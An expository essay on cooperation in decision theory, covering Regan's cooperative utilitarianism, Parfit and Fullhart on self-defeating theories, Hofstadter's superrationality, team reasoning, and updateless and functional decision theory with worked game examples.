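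Singer suggested giving each participant an equal share of the credit for what a group achieves. Regan tests this on an imagined case with a hundred people. If at least sixty take part, they secure a benefit of 50, while anyone who stays out produces 1 on her own. If fifty-nine are already taking part, the next person's share would be 50/60, which is less than 1, so she would stay out and the benefit of 50 would be lost.

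### Regan's adaptable theory

According to Regan, an adequate theory would guarantee that anyone who satisfies it produces the best consequences she can in her situation, as act utilitarianism does. It would also guarantee that if everybody satisfies it, they together produce the best consequences that any pattern of behavior could. He also defines a stronger condition. A theory is adaptable if, in any situation, the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, together produce the best consequences they can, given what everyone else does. For example, a theory would not be adaptable if it worked for one follower and for a whole population of three but failed when only two of the three followed it.

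Adaptability is also more demanding than the collective success test, because it applies even when only some agents are followers, and it compares every pattern of behavior, including those in which the followers act differently from one another.

Regan proves that no theory of the usual kind, which he calls exclusively act-oriented, can be adaptable. Whether an agent satisfies such a theory depends only on which act he performs. For Whiff and Poof, this means that once we fix what Poof does, the theory permits at least one of Whiff's two acts, and Whiff satisfies the theory if and only if he performs a permitted act. Now suppose that such a theory is adaptable.

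1. Let Poof not push. An adaptable theory ensures that each follower does the best he can in his situation, so if Whiff satisfies it he must not push, which yields 6 instead of 0.
2. The theory has to permit at least one act. It therefore permits not pushing, and nothing else.
3. The same reasoning applies to Poof when Whiff does not push.
4. So if neither man pushes, both satisfy the theory. They produce 6 when they could have produced 10, which contradicts the assumption that the theory is adaptable.

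The proof leaves open only theories that require something besides an act. Regan illustrates this with a deliberately silly theory that tells each man to push if the other pushes, and otherwise to refrain from pushing while thinking of a larger number than the other is thinking of. They cannot both think of the larger number, so they both satisfy the theory only if they both push. A flawless method for finding the act that act utilitarianism requires would not help, since two people could each apply it correctly and both refrain.

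His own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, tells each agent first to identify the other agents who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences. She should then do her part in the best plan for the group consisting of herself and those agents, taking as given what everyone outside the group does.

Suppose that Poof is selfish and will not push. Whiff finds that he has nobody to cooperate with, so he does the best he can by not pushing. As *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains, only Whiff then satisfies the theory. If both are willing to cooperate and each recognizes this in the other, they follow the best plan for the pair and both push. If neither pushes, at least one of them was unwilling, misjudged the other or failed to do his part, and so has not satisfied the theory. Under the dictatorship, 600 willing people who had identified one another would rise up, while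 300 would stay at home if they knew that nobody else would join them.

Under the theory, whether someone cooperates depends on their motives and beliefs as well as their acts. Regan imagines a selfish Poof who pushes only because he is mistaken about his own interests. Whiff should push too, and the outcome is then worth 10. Even so, Poof has not cooperated, and Whiff has not cooperated with him.

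The economist Roy Harrod had suggested a similar idea much earlier, and the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed it as circular or self-contradictory. The idea looks circular because Whiff must find out whether Poof is cooperating before he can decide what to do, but whether Poof is cooperating seems to depend on what Poof has found out about Whiff. Regan's two steps separate being willing to cooperate from deciding which act to perform. Poof can be willing before he knows what the plan will be, so Whiff can look for that willingness without predicting whether Poof will push. Each must still judge the other correctly, and Regan spends a chapter and a technical appendix arguing that this mutual dependence is harmless. A similar circularity arises in later work on computer programs that inspect each other before they act.

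Regan admits that his definition of adaptability is defective because it ignores any effects of the reasoning itself, apart from the acts it leads to. If a mind-reader punished people for reasoning in the two steps, cooperative utilitarianism would still require them to do it. The theory is also difficult to apply in practice when two plans are equally good. The two identical robots that must go to different charging bays could each know that the other was willing to cooperate and still have no way to tell which of them should go left.

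### Is it an objection to a theory that it defeats itself?

Derek Parfit gave the standard classification of self-defeating theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A theory gives each person aims, such as making her own life go well or making things go well for everyone. It is self-defeating if following it, or trying to, leaves those aims less well achieved. Parfit classifies these theories by whether the worse result comes from successfully following the theory or from trying to, and by whether one person doing so is enough to cause it.

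| Kind of self-defeat | When it occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly individual | Someone who successfully follows the theory certainly achieves her own aims less well than if she had not | Present-aim theory, for a person whose preferences will change |
| Directly collective | If all successfully follow the theory, they certainly achieve the aims of each less well than if none had | Self-interest theory in the prisoner's dilemma |
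| Indirectly individual | Someone who tries to follow the theory achieves her aims less well than if she had not tried | An egoist whose constant self-interest keeps her from having real friends |
| Indirectly collective | If all try to follow the theory, they achieve its aims less well than if they had not tried | Act utilitarians who lose one another's trust, if Hodgson is right |

*Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) illustrates the first kind with a Russian nobleman, adapted from Parfit. At 20 he is fervently left-wing, and he knows he will be equally fervently right-wing by middle age. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give another $50,000 to right-wing ones. If he acts on his preferences each time, he will make both gifts and they will cancel out. At both ages he would rather make neither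 gift than both.

Philosophers often answer indirect self-defeat by saying that a theory can be the correct standard for judging acts without being a good method for choosing them. This reply does not help with direct self-defeat, because the agents have met the standard and the result is still bad.

Act utilitarianism is not directly self-defeating by Parfit's definitions, because following it never makes the worse result certain. Whiff and Poof also follow it when they both push. Fullhart adds the term "possibly directly self-defeating" for theories like this, which people can successfully follow in a way that achieves the theory's aims less well. Certain collective self-defeat resembles the prisoner's dilemma, where the only stable policy fails the test of collective success, while possible self-defeat resembles Hi-Lo, where one stable policy fails that test and another passes. Parfit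 thought possible self-defeat was less objectionable, but many philosophers, including Regan, have rejected theories because of it.

Fullhart argues that neither kind is a reason to reject a theory. One objection is that self-defeating theories are inconsistent. Under self-interest theory, each prisoner should defect, yet mutual defection ranks below mutual cooperation, so whatever the two of them do seems to be wrong. Fullhart replies that the two verdicts concern different sets of options. When we ask what one prisoner should do, we compare that prisoner's acts and treat the other's act as part of the circumstances, but when we ask what the pair should do, we compare combinations of acts. A theory can therefore recommend each act and reject the combination without contradicting itself. This part of his defense is convincing, and it applies equally to Whiff and Poof.

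Even a consistent theory might fail to guide anyone, because a prisoner cannot both defect and do his part in mutual cooperation. Fullhart holds that only the verdict on the single act should guide him. He imagines 100,000 people whose government controls them with electric bracelets. The bracelets stop working, and a revolt would succeed if everyone took theirs off, but anyone who does so in a failed revolt faces torture and death. The best plan for the group is to revolt, but each person can be almost certain that somebody will lose her nerve, so each should leave her bracelet on. He argues that advice based on the best combination leaves out what the agent knows about how the others are likely to behave.

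That seems to excuse people too easily. Fullhart also discusses a case from David Estlund in which a patient will die unless two doctors, Slice and Patch, both come in to operate. If only one comes, she will die in greater distress. Each doctor has a child at home with flu that is not life-threatening, and each knows that the other will stay home regardless. Fullhart concludes that each doctor ought to stay home but still deserves blame, because he would have stayed home even if the other had been willing to come. The theory's ranking of combinations therefore still gives grounds for criticizing people, even when it should not guide what they do. Regan would criticize the doctors more directly, because neither was willing to cooperate and so neither did what cooperative utilitarianism requires.

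Parfit regarded morality as "essentially a collective code", an answer to the question of how we should all act. He therefore held that a moral theory fails if it is directly self-defeating at the collective level. A theory of individual rationality, such as the self-interest theory, answers a different question and need not fail for this reason.

Fullhart is willing to grant this for morality. But he points out that a requirement belonging only to morality cannot settle what a person should do all things considered when morality requires her to cooperate and defecting is in her self-interest. He also reports two difficulties for Parfit's view. Ryan Preston-Roedder argued in 2014 that Parfit counts the effects of everyone following a code but not the effects of its being the accepted code, such as the possible loss of moral support for people's closest relationships. The second difficulty,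 which Fullhart connects with work by Nicholas Southwood, is that it is hard to define a collective code so that it excludes theories that are certain to defeat themselves but allows those that only might, as Parfit wanted.

Fullhart's case for judging single acts is strongest where agents have good evidence about one another, as the bracelet-wearers and the doctors do. Whiff and Poof may have no such evidence. Whiff should push if he is more than 37.5% confident that Poof will, and otherwise he should not, but act utilitarianism gives him no way to work out how confident to be. Fullhart also relies on the prisoners acting independently. He says it would be a mistake for either to reason as if he could simply choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection, though this might be reasonable if the two were choosing together.

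## Superrationality and team reasoning

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argues that players who know they reason alike should choose between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting, which is very nearly the choice that Fullhart rules out. He calls such players superrational, and he intends his argument to apply to people who care only about themselves.

In 1983 Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who then wrote a column for Scientific American, sent twenty friends a prisoner's dilemma by letter. Each had to choose whether to cooperate or defect without consulting anyone, and Hofstadter matched each answer against the other nineteen. In each match, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

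### Hofstadter's argument

1. All the players face the same problem, and all know that everyone will settle it by reasoning alone.
2. If reasoning settles the problem, it gives everyone the same answer.
3. So either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect.
4. So each player should compare only those two outcomes and choose the act that leads to the better one.
5. Universal cooperation pays her $57 and universal defection pays her $19.
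6. So she should cooperate.

Hofstadter supports premise 2 by comparing reasoning with arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. Superrational players must also rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on that, and so on without end. Hofstadter thinks they can grasp all of this at once by noticing that their situation is symmetric.

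Premise 2 applies only if the problem has a rational solution. One of the friends, the mathematician Bob Wolf, said that the problem was a paradox with no rational solution, and chose D. If he was right, the players have no reason to expect that they will all choose alike.

Sugden's argument for Nash equilibrium starts from almost the same premises as Hofstadter's, but Sugden's players choose best replies to one another's predicted strategies, so they defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The arguments differ at step 4, where Sugden has each player hold the other's strategy fixed while she considers her options, and Hofstadter has her hold fixed the fact that their strategies will match.

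### From matching choices to choosing for everyone

Critics focus on step 4. A page on LessWrong, an online forum, points out that Hofstadter never published a full theory and describes his principle as reasoning as if one controlled the other player's policy.

The economist Ken Binmore calls this the fallacy of the twins. He accepts that two rational players in a symmetric game will choose alike, but argues that we learn this only after each has compared all her options. Symmetry doesn't remove any of those options beforehand, and because the comparison favors defecting, both players will defect. If they were unable to choose differently from each other, they would face a single decision between two outcomes, which is an easy choice and not a prisoner's dilemma. Amadae (2015) reports in *Prisoners of Reason* that Binmore also calls reasoning from symmetry magical thinking, and that game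 theorists widely dismiss it.

The philosophers Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green make a related objection. Even if a player knows that her choice will match the other's, that does not justify choosing as if she controlled both. Two neighbors who always carry umbrellas when rain is forecast will match every day, but if one left hers at home, the other would still carry one.

Hofstadter denies that his argument needs any such influence. Suppose the other players' answers already lie in sealed envelopes on your desk. If the problem were the division and you corrected your answer from 49 to 39, you would change your mind about what the other answers were, but you would not think the answers themselves had changed. He says the same is true when a player's reasoning leads her from D to C.

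Hofstadter's players find the right answer differently from the schoolgirl doing division. She calculates that the quotient is 39 and infers that the boy wrote 39, without considering whether it would be good if everyone wrote it. The players have no separate way of finding the right answer, and they identify it by comparing what everyone would get if they all gave each answer. So the universality of reason may support step 3, but it does not justify step 4.

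Evidential decision theory (EDT) offers a justification. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, an agent who follows EDT compares

p(C₂ | C₁) × R + p(D₂ | C₁) × S for cooperating with

p(C₂ | D₁) × T + p(D₂ | D₁) × P for defecting,

where p(C₂ | D₁), for example, is the probability that the other player cooperates given that she defects. If she is certain that the choices will match, the terms with S and T vanish and she compares R with P, which is step 4. She need not control the other player, because her choice only has to be good enough evidence of his.

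Step 4 is then no more secure than EDT. A defender of causal decision theory will reject it, as with exact copies. The evidential reply also fails once the envelopes are open. A player who looked inside and saw nineteen Cs would learn nothing more about the others from her own choice, so under EDT she should defect and collect $95 instead of $57.

### If the others will cooperate, why not defect?

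A player can run into the same trouble with the envelopes closed. Suppose Hofstadter's argument convinces her that the others will cooperate. If k of them do, she gets 3k dollars by cooperating and 5k + (19 − k) dollars by defecting. Defecting therefore earns her 19 + k dollars more, from $19 if nobody else cooperates to $38 if everybody else does. Her expected gain from defecting grows as she becomes more confident in the argument for cooperating.

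Scott Buresh, another of the friends, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then worked out what each choice would earn him against that many cooperators, and defected. Hofstadter points out that the calculation would have favored defecting whatever the estimate. Buresh had used his own thinking to predict everyone else's, but his prediction left out the final calculation that led him to defect.

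Hofstadter must therefore forbid a player to treat her prediction of the others' choices as fixed. She may believe that they will reach the same choice as she does by the same reasoning, whether that is to cooperate or to defect, but she may not first conclude that they will cooperate and then decide what to do.

Hofstadter supports this with a story about two concerts on the same evening. You want to hear Concert A, but you would love a report on Concert B from your friend Jane, who shares your taste in music. Her report would be valuable only because of that shared taste, which is also why she will go to Concert A. He says the same of defecting: "Choosing D undermines your reasons for doing so."

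That is true of a player who defects because she hopes to profit from cooperators. But Hofstadter's friend David Policansky defected without predicting what anyone else would do. He reasoned that D pays more than C whatever the others do. The concert story does not address this reasoning, so Hofstadter has to rely on the claim that only the matching outcomes count.

Constant cooperation still fails the stability test, but a superrational player would reply that this is the wrong test for people who reason exactly alike.

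### The Platonia dilemma

In another of Hofstadter's problems, no act is good for everybody to choose. A trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, who may each reply by telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one replies, that person gets a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The players do not know who the others are, may not try to find out, and may not share the prize.

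If everyone responds, nobody wins, and if no one responds, nobody wins either. Players who are bound to follow the same policy can still do better by using chance. Suppose each responds with probability p. A given player is the only one to respond with probability p(1 − p)¹⁹, so the probability that one of the twenty wins is

20p(1 − p)¹⁹.

The probability of a win has derivative 20(1 − p)¹⁸(1 − 20p), so it rises until p reaches 1/20 and then falls. Each player should roll a twenty-sided die and respond only if one particular face comes up, which gives a 37.7% chance that someone wins. For N players, the best value of p is 1/N, and the chance of a win is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ⁻¹. As the group grows, this chance approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%.

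| Everyone responds with probability | Chance that someone wins | Each player's chance of winning | Chance of winning for a player who always responds, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1/40 | 30.9% | 1.5% | 61.8% |
| 1/20 | 37.7% | 1.9% | 37.7% |
| 1/10 | 27.0% | 1.4% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Responding with probability 1/20 is the best shared policy, but it is not stable. If the others kept to it, a player who always responded would win twenty times as often as one who followed it too. Tohmé and Viglizzo show in *Superrational types* (2018) that in every equilibrium of this game at least one player responds for certain. The only stable shared policy is therefore for all twenty to respond, which guarantees that nobody wins.

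The superrational solution requires each player to randomize independently. If all twenty took their random number from the same newspaper, either all of them would respond or none would. The same would be true of twenty copies of a program that generated "random" numbers from the same starting value.

The players also need to agree on how many of them there are, though a moderate error reduces the chance that someone wins surprisingly little. If all twenty believed that there were forty of them, they would each respond with probability 1/40, and someone would still win 30.9% of the time. Larger errors reduce the chance more, and in an open contest it may be that nobody knows the number of players. When Hofstadter later held an open contest for his readers, he could only guess that about 10,000 people had seriously considered it.

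Many people object that a player whose die comes up wrong has nothing to lose by responding anyway. Hofstadter answers that if she does, she never really decided to abide by the die. He also imagines a button that rolls the die and then irrevocably acts on the result. But the button takes away her later choice, and his remark about real decisions gives her no reason to hold back when she still has that choice.

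She cannot find the reason by going through the superrational argument again after the roll. Suppose she has rolled badly and assumes that everyone else who rolled badly will now choose as she does. If they all stay out, she cannot win. If they all respond with some new probability r, she wins with probability

r × (19/20 × (1 − r))¹⁹,

which is highest when r is 1/20. So she should roll again. But if everybody allows themselves a second roll, the chance that anyone wins drops from 37.7% to 27.8%, and if they go on rolling until they get the face they want, all twenty respond. Superrational players get the best result only if they apply the argument once, to a policy for the whole problem, before they have seen how their dice fall.

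### Making the idea exact

Tohmé and Viglizzo formalize Hofstadter's idea by calling an act superrationally justifiable if no player would get more from everyone choosing a different act. A game is symmetric if all the players have the same acts available and swapping two players merely swaps their payoffs. Every symmetric game with finitely many acts has a superrationally justifiable act, and the same holds for mixed strategies. Other games may have none. For example, if a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet, no shared choice is best for both.

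Tohmé and Viglizzo then ask what the players would have to believe. In game theory, a player's "type" is everything she believes about the others, including what they believe. A player of superrational type is certain that all the others are of her own type and that they will choose a particular superrationally justifiable act. These beliefs alone don't make her cooperate, so Tohmé and Viglizzo also assume, as part of how superrational players see their problem, that she does whatever she is certain the others will do. This rule serves the same purpose as step 4. If there is only one superrationally justifiable act, players with these beliefs who follow the rule will all choose it.

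In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) extends superrationality to asymmetric games. He assumes that each player predicts the others' choices correctly, and would also have done so if the others had chosen differently. This replaces the assumption that the players will choose alike. A player who considers switching must therefore suppose that the others would have foreseen the switch and responded to it.

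This allows a different answer to Binmore. Fourny follows the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy in separating causal independence from counterfactual independence. Even if my choice has no effect on yours, it may still be true that you would have chosen differently if I had. Fourny's players rely on that counterfactual claim and do not treat their choices merely as evidence. Someone who thinks the claim is false for ordinary players will reject his solution for the same reason as before.

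Fourny finds the solution by deleting every outcome that gives some player less than she could guarantee herself, then repeating this with the remaining outcomes. In the report's prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, which removes the two outcomes in which somebody gets 0. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. Cooperating now guarantees 2, which removes mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation as the solution.

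One of his asymmetric examples works in the same way.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee herself 5 by choosing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee himself 3 by choosing Right. Eliminating every outcome that gives either player less than his or her guarantee leaves (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Among these, Top guarantees her 6 and Left guarantees him 8, so only (6, 8) remains. Both players prefer it to the game's only Nash equilibrium, (5, 6), though she could get 7 by switching to Bottom if he did not foresee it.

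Fourny proves that no game has more than one such solution, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. But he leaves out randomizing and requires that no player be indifferent between two outcomes, so his method does not cover the Platonia dilemma. Some games, such as Chicken, have no solution. A driver can guarantee herself 1 by yielding, which rules out the crash. Daring then guarantees 4, but no outcome gives 4 to both drivers. Under Hofstadter's own rule, both would yield.

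The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass make weaker assumptions. They rule out a strategy only if its highest possible payoff is lower than another strategy's lowest possible payoff. This standard suits a player who has no idea how the others' choices depend on hers. Fourny (2017) proves in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* that superrational choices in symmetric games always survive this standard, even when players apply it repeatedly. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma also survives, because it might yield 3 while cooperating might yield 0, so these assumptions permit cooperation but do not require it.

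Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, starts from agents who can read one another's programs. Each agent chooses a rule for responding to the other's action, and the outcome is the long-run pattern of actions when the agents keep applying their rules to each other. The rules must include a little randomness so that there is only one long-run pattern. To choose among equilibria, Kosoy supposes that agents sometimes pick inferior options, with worse options picked much less often, and then lets this tendency shrink to zero.

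Kosoy expected this to leave only mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but did not prove it. Each agent would always cooperate in response to cooperation and very occasionally in response to defection, so the pair would eventually reach mutual cooperation and stay there. The method gives at least one solution for every game, though Kosoy left open whether the solutions are always efficient. It does not require the agents to be alike, since they cooperate because each can see how the other would respond.

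### "What should we do?"

Superrational players also do well in Hi-Lo, where two friends want to meet at the better of two parties. If they are bound to choose alike, the better party (High) is worth 3 to each and the other (Low) is worth 2, so they choose High. But requiring similar minds for this is odd, since two friends who think quite differently would surely both go to the better party.

It is surprisingly hard to say why both friends should go to High. A friend who looks for a best reply learns only that she should go wherever the other goes, and she cannot infer where that will be from common knowledge of rationality. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, counts this as one of several failures of standard game theory. He concludes that choosing the equilibrium that is better for everybody has no rational justification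 in the standard theory, however compelling it seems.

Caring about each other does not help the friends either. If each added the other's payoff to her own, the two matches would be worth 6 and 4 instead of 3 and 2, and both would still be equilibria.

Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach concluded that people who find High obvious are answering a different question, "What should we do?", and then doing their part. The philosopher Natalie Gold and Sugden set out this team reasoning as a pattern of inference, which runs roughly as follows.

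1. We are the members of a group, and each of us identifies with it.
2. Each of us wants to achieve the group's aim as fully as possible.
3. One combination of acts achieves it better than any other.
4. So each of us should do her part in that combination.

In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both friends to go to High, so each goes to High. Neither needs to predict the other's choice first. For the footballer who asked why he should go right, the reason is likewise that going right is his part in the team's best plan. In both games, team reasoners' policy also passes the consistency, stability and collective success tests.

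The footballer could object that his part is useless unless his teammate does hers. Sugden's version of the theory therefore requires assurance, meaning that a person reasons as a team member only if she has reason to believe that the others do too. She can judge how the others reason before anyone has settled on an act, so the requirement avoids the circularity that faced Hodgson's act utilitarians. Regan similarly told agents to identify willing cooperators before choosing a plan.

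If two combinations are equally good, as they are for the robots at the charging bays, team reasoning does not determine which one to choose, and neither does Regan's theory.

### When some people do not reason as a team

Bacharach's "circumspect team reasoning" allows for doubt about whether the other players will reason as team members. Each player does so with a known probability, ω, and otherwise acts in a way the team can anticipate. The team reasoners choose the plan that is best for the group, given that some members may not carry it out.

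Suppose that in Hi-Lo anyone who does not reason as a team member goes to Low out of habit. If the plan is for team reasoners to go to High, both friends do so with probability ω² and get 3, and neither does with probability (1 − ω)² and they get 2. Otherwise they miss each other. On average the plan is worth

3ω² + 2(1 − ω)².

A plan to go to Low is worth 2 for certain, so High is the better plan only if ω is above 0.8. This threshold is higher than the one for individual reasoning. If ω is 0.6 and the other team reasoners are going to High, a friend choosing only for herself should go there too, since High is then worth 1.8 to her and Low 0.8. But as a plan for both friends, High is worth only 1.4. If people who did not reason as team members tossed a coin to choose a party, High would be the better plan for any ω above zero.

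In the prisoner's dilemma, whether a team reasoner should cooperate depends on what the group wants. With the payoffs used earlier, the players' payoffs total 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does. If the group wants the highest total, a team reasoner should cooperate even when she is nearly certain that the other player will defect, which makes her easy to exploit. A group might instead think it worse for one member to exploit the other than for both to defect. If it values mutual cooperation at 2, mutual defection at 1 and exploitation at 0, a team reasoner should cooperate only if ω is above two thirds, assuming that players who do not reason as team members defect.

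Hofstadter had a similar worry, which he called reverberant doubt. In a game that Wolf invented, twenty people each have a button. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. Otherwise, those who push get $100 and the rest get nothing. Hofstadter feared that someone who wavered very slightly would realize that everyone else must be wavering too. It would then seem likely that at least one person would push, which would give them all a reason to push.

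With these payoffs, a slight doubt about the others should not lead a player to push. If each of the others refrains with probability q, refraining is worth 1,000q¹⁹ dollars on average, which is more than $100 when q is above about 0.886. If each has a 1% chance of pushing, refraining is still worth about $826. Players who care about average winnings should push only if they think each of the others has more than about an 11% chance of pushing, though people who dislike risk might push sooner.

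### Similar minds and shared aims

Amadae imagines several prisoners who reason differently about the same dilemma. The "Team Member" identifies with the pair and stays silent because the two of them do better that way. The "Platonic Reasoner" believes that reason is universal and that his partner must therefore choose as he does. He stays silent because mutual silence is better than mutual confession.

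The Platonic Reasoner, who reasons as Hofstadter recommends, can be entirely selfish, but he must believe that his partner thinks as he does. Two selfish copies of one program could use his argument with no common aim. The Team Member does need a common aim, though his partner can have a very different mind as long as she also sees herself as one of the pair.

Another difference is that a superrational player compares only plans in which everyone uses the same strategy, while a team can give its members different roles. A team that wanted one of its members to win the trillionaire's billion would ideally choose one member to respond and have the rest stay out, which would guarantee the win. But players who knew nothing about one another would have no way to settle on the same person, so each would have to respond with probability 1/20, as superrational players do.

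A selfish player may ask why she should take the group's point of view. Bacharach's answer was mainly psychological. Some situations lead people to think of themselves as "we", and they can then reason about what to do as a group, but rationality does not require them to think that way. This matters little in Hi-Lo, where the group's aim is also each friend's own. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, doing her part leaves a player one point worse off whatever the other does, and team reasoning gives her no reason to accept that loss unless she already identifies with the pair.

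## Choosing a policy instead of an act in updateless and functional decision theory

In the trillionaire's contest, superrational players did best if they chose a policy before they saw their dice and then kept to it. But Hofstadter gave a player with a bad roll no reason to stay out. Updateless decision theory (UDT) provides one by having an agent choose the policy that looks best from her prior, meaning her beliefs before any observations, and then do whatever that policy prescribes for what she has observed. In the contest, a player whose die comes up wrong stays out because she still evaluates policies by her beliefs from before the roll.

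Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009. According to the forum's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory*, he was partly guessing at a theory that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had not yet published. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) later set out that theory's successor, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) find two ideas behind UDT. It chooses among policies instead of acts, and it treats a choice as the output of a computation that may also be running elsewhere.

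### One computation in several places

Much as Hofstadter compared his players to two children doing the same division, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and her copy to two calculators doing the same sum. The agent and her copy compute the same decision function, so the behavior of each depends on what that function outputs, a relation they call subjunctive dependence. An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if the function she is computing had a certain output, and she supposes that everyone else who computes it would act on that output too. In symbols,

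FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what she has observed, and V for the value of the outcome. G is a graph showing which facts depend on which others, including facts about what functions output. The "do" operator sets one variable, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

The formula for causal decision theory (CDT) is similar, but the agent sets only her own physical act. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, her act does not change the copy's choice, so she defects. Setting the function's output changes both choices, so an agent who follows FDT cooperates. This also supports the disputed step in Hofstadter's argument, where the player compares only the matching outcomes. A function has only one output for each input, so the two choices must match.

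Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends cooperating with a copy, but it differs from FDT when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. An agent who follows EDT refrains, because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. An agent who follows FDT smokes, because the lesion does not compute her decision, and whether she has it does not depend on what her decision function returns.

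McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for Dai's first version, UDT 1.0. On receiving input X, the algorithm returns the output Y that maximizes

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible history E of the world. U(E) is the value of that history, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that it would happen if the algorithm returned Y on input X. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and does not explain exactly how it works. In UDT 1.0, as in FDT, an observation determines which response the agent is choosing, but she does not use it to revise her probabilities for the state of the world.

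### Two copies with different labels

Dai later found a problem that UDT 1.0 could not reliably solve. Suppose you have just been copied, and the two copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise, neither gets anything. This is the game of the two robots and the charging bays, except that the players now have labels to tell them apart.

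UDT 1.0 evaluates one response at a time, so copy 1 has to estimate what copy 2 would do if she herself chose A. If her choosing A would mean that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry her choosing B would mean that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If her choosing A would instead mean that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry both options are worth $10. Either way, she has no reason to prefer one option. Copy 2 reasons in the same way, and if both break the tie by taking the first option on the list, they both choose A and get nothing.

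A different M would avoid this. If copy 1 were certain that copy 2 would choose B regardless, and copy 2 were certain that copy 1 would choose A regardless, copy 1 would do best by choosing A and copy 2 by choosing B. But the reverse predictions would work equally well, and UDT 1.0 gives the copies no way to arrive at one pair of predictions instead of the other.

Dai's improved version, UDT 1.1, evaluates whole maps from inputs to outputs. For each map f, the algorithm computes

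EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

It finds the best map before considering its own input, then looks up the response to that input. Dai's problem has four maps.

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps tie for best. Since the copies run the same program, they all break the tie in favor of the same map, and each then looks up a different act in it. The resulting policy passes the consistency, stability and collective success tests.

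The tie-breaking rule is essential because two programs with different authors might list the labels in different orders, choose different maps and collide. The labels are also essential, because without them the copies, like the robots, could do no better than toss coins.

UDT 1.0 can also go wrong when there is no tie. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and offers her $10 or $20. She gets nothing unless her choice matches what a simulation of her chooses on seeing the other side of the coin. If she treats the simulation's choice as independent of hers and is more than two thirds confident that it will take $10, she should take $10 as well. The simulation may reason the same way, so her prediction could easily come true. This is Hi-Lo played against oneself, and an agent who compares whole maps always takes the $20.

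### Ten people and a coin

In Dai's problem, the agent has to choose her responses together. The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh devised another problem where the difficulty is what to do with evidence. Originally, twenty people each drew a marble from a bucket that held either eighteen green marbles and two red ones or the reverse. The outcome depended on whether everyone with a green marble agreed to a deal. *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates it with ten people who all want to raise money for a charity.

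An organizer puts the ten in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks one of them at random to be a "decider", and if it lands tails, he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but nothing about the others. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If they all say "nay", he donates $700. If they all say "yea", he donates $1,000 if the coin landed tails but only $100 if it landed heads. If they disagree, he donates nothing.

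Before the toss, a shared policy of saying "yea" is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, so "nay" is better. Now suppose one of them learns she is a decider. This was nine times as likely after tails as after heads, so she should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. "Yea" now seems worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910.

Commenters disagreed about where the mistake lies. She is right that tails is 90% likely given that she is a decider, and that the expected donation is then $910 if every decider says "yea". But the same policy also determines the donation when she is not a decider. Heads is then 90% likely, and the policy raises only $190 on average. She has an even chance of being a decider, so the policy's expected donation is $550, the average of $910 and $190.

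| | All deciders say "yea" | All deciders say "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone learns her role | $550 | $700 |
| Given that she is a decider | $910 | $700 |
| Given that she is not a decider | $190 | $700 |

A decider who argues for "yea" therefore mixes two ways of reasoning. She treats her choice as settling what every decider says, which makes sense if she is choosing a policy for all of them, but she counts only the cases in which she is a decider. An agent who follows UDT counts all the cases and says "nay". Only deciders have anything to choose, so even UDT 1.0 gets this right.

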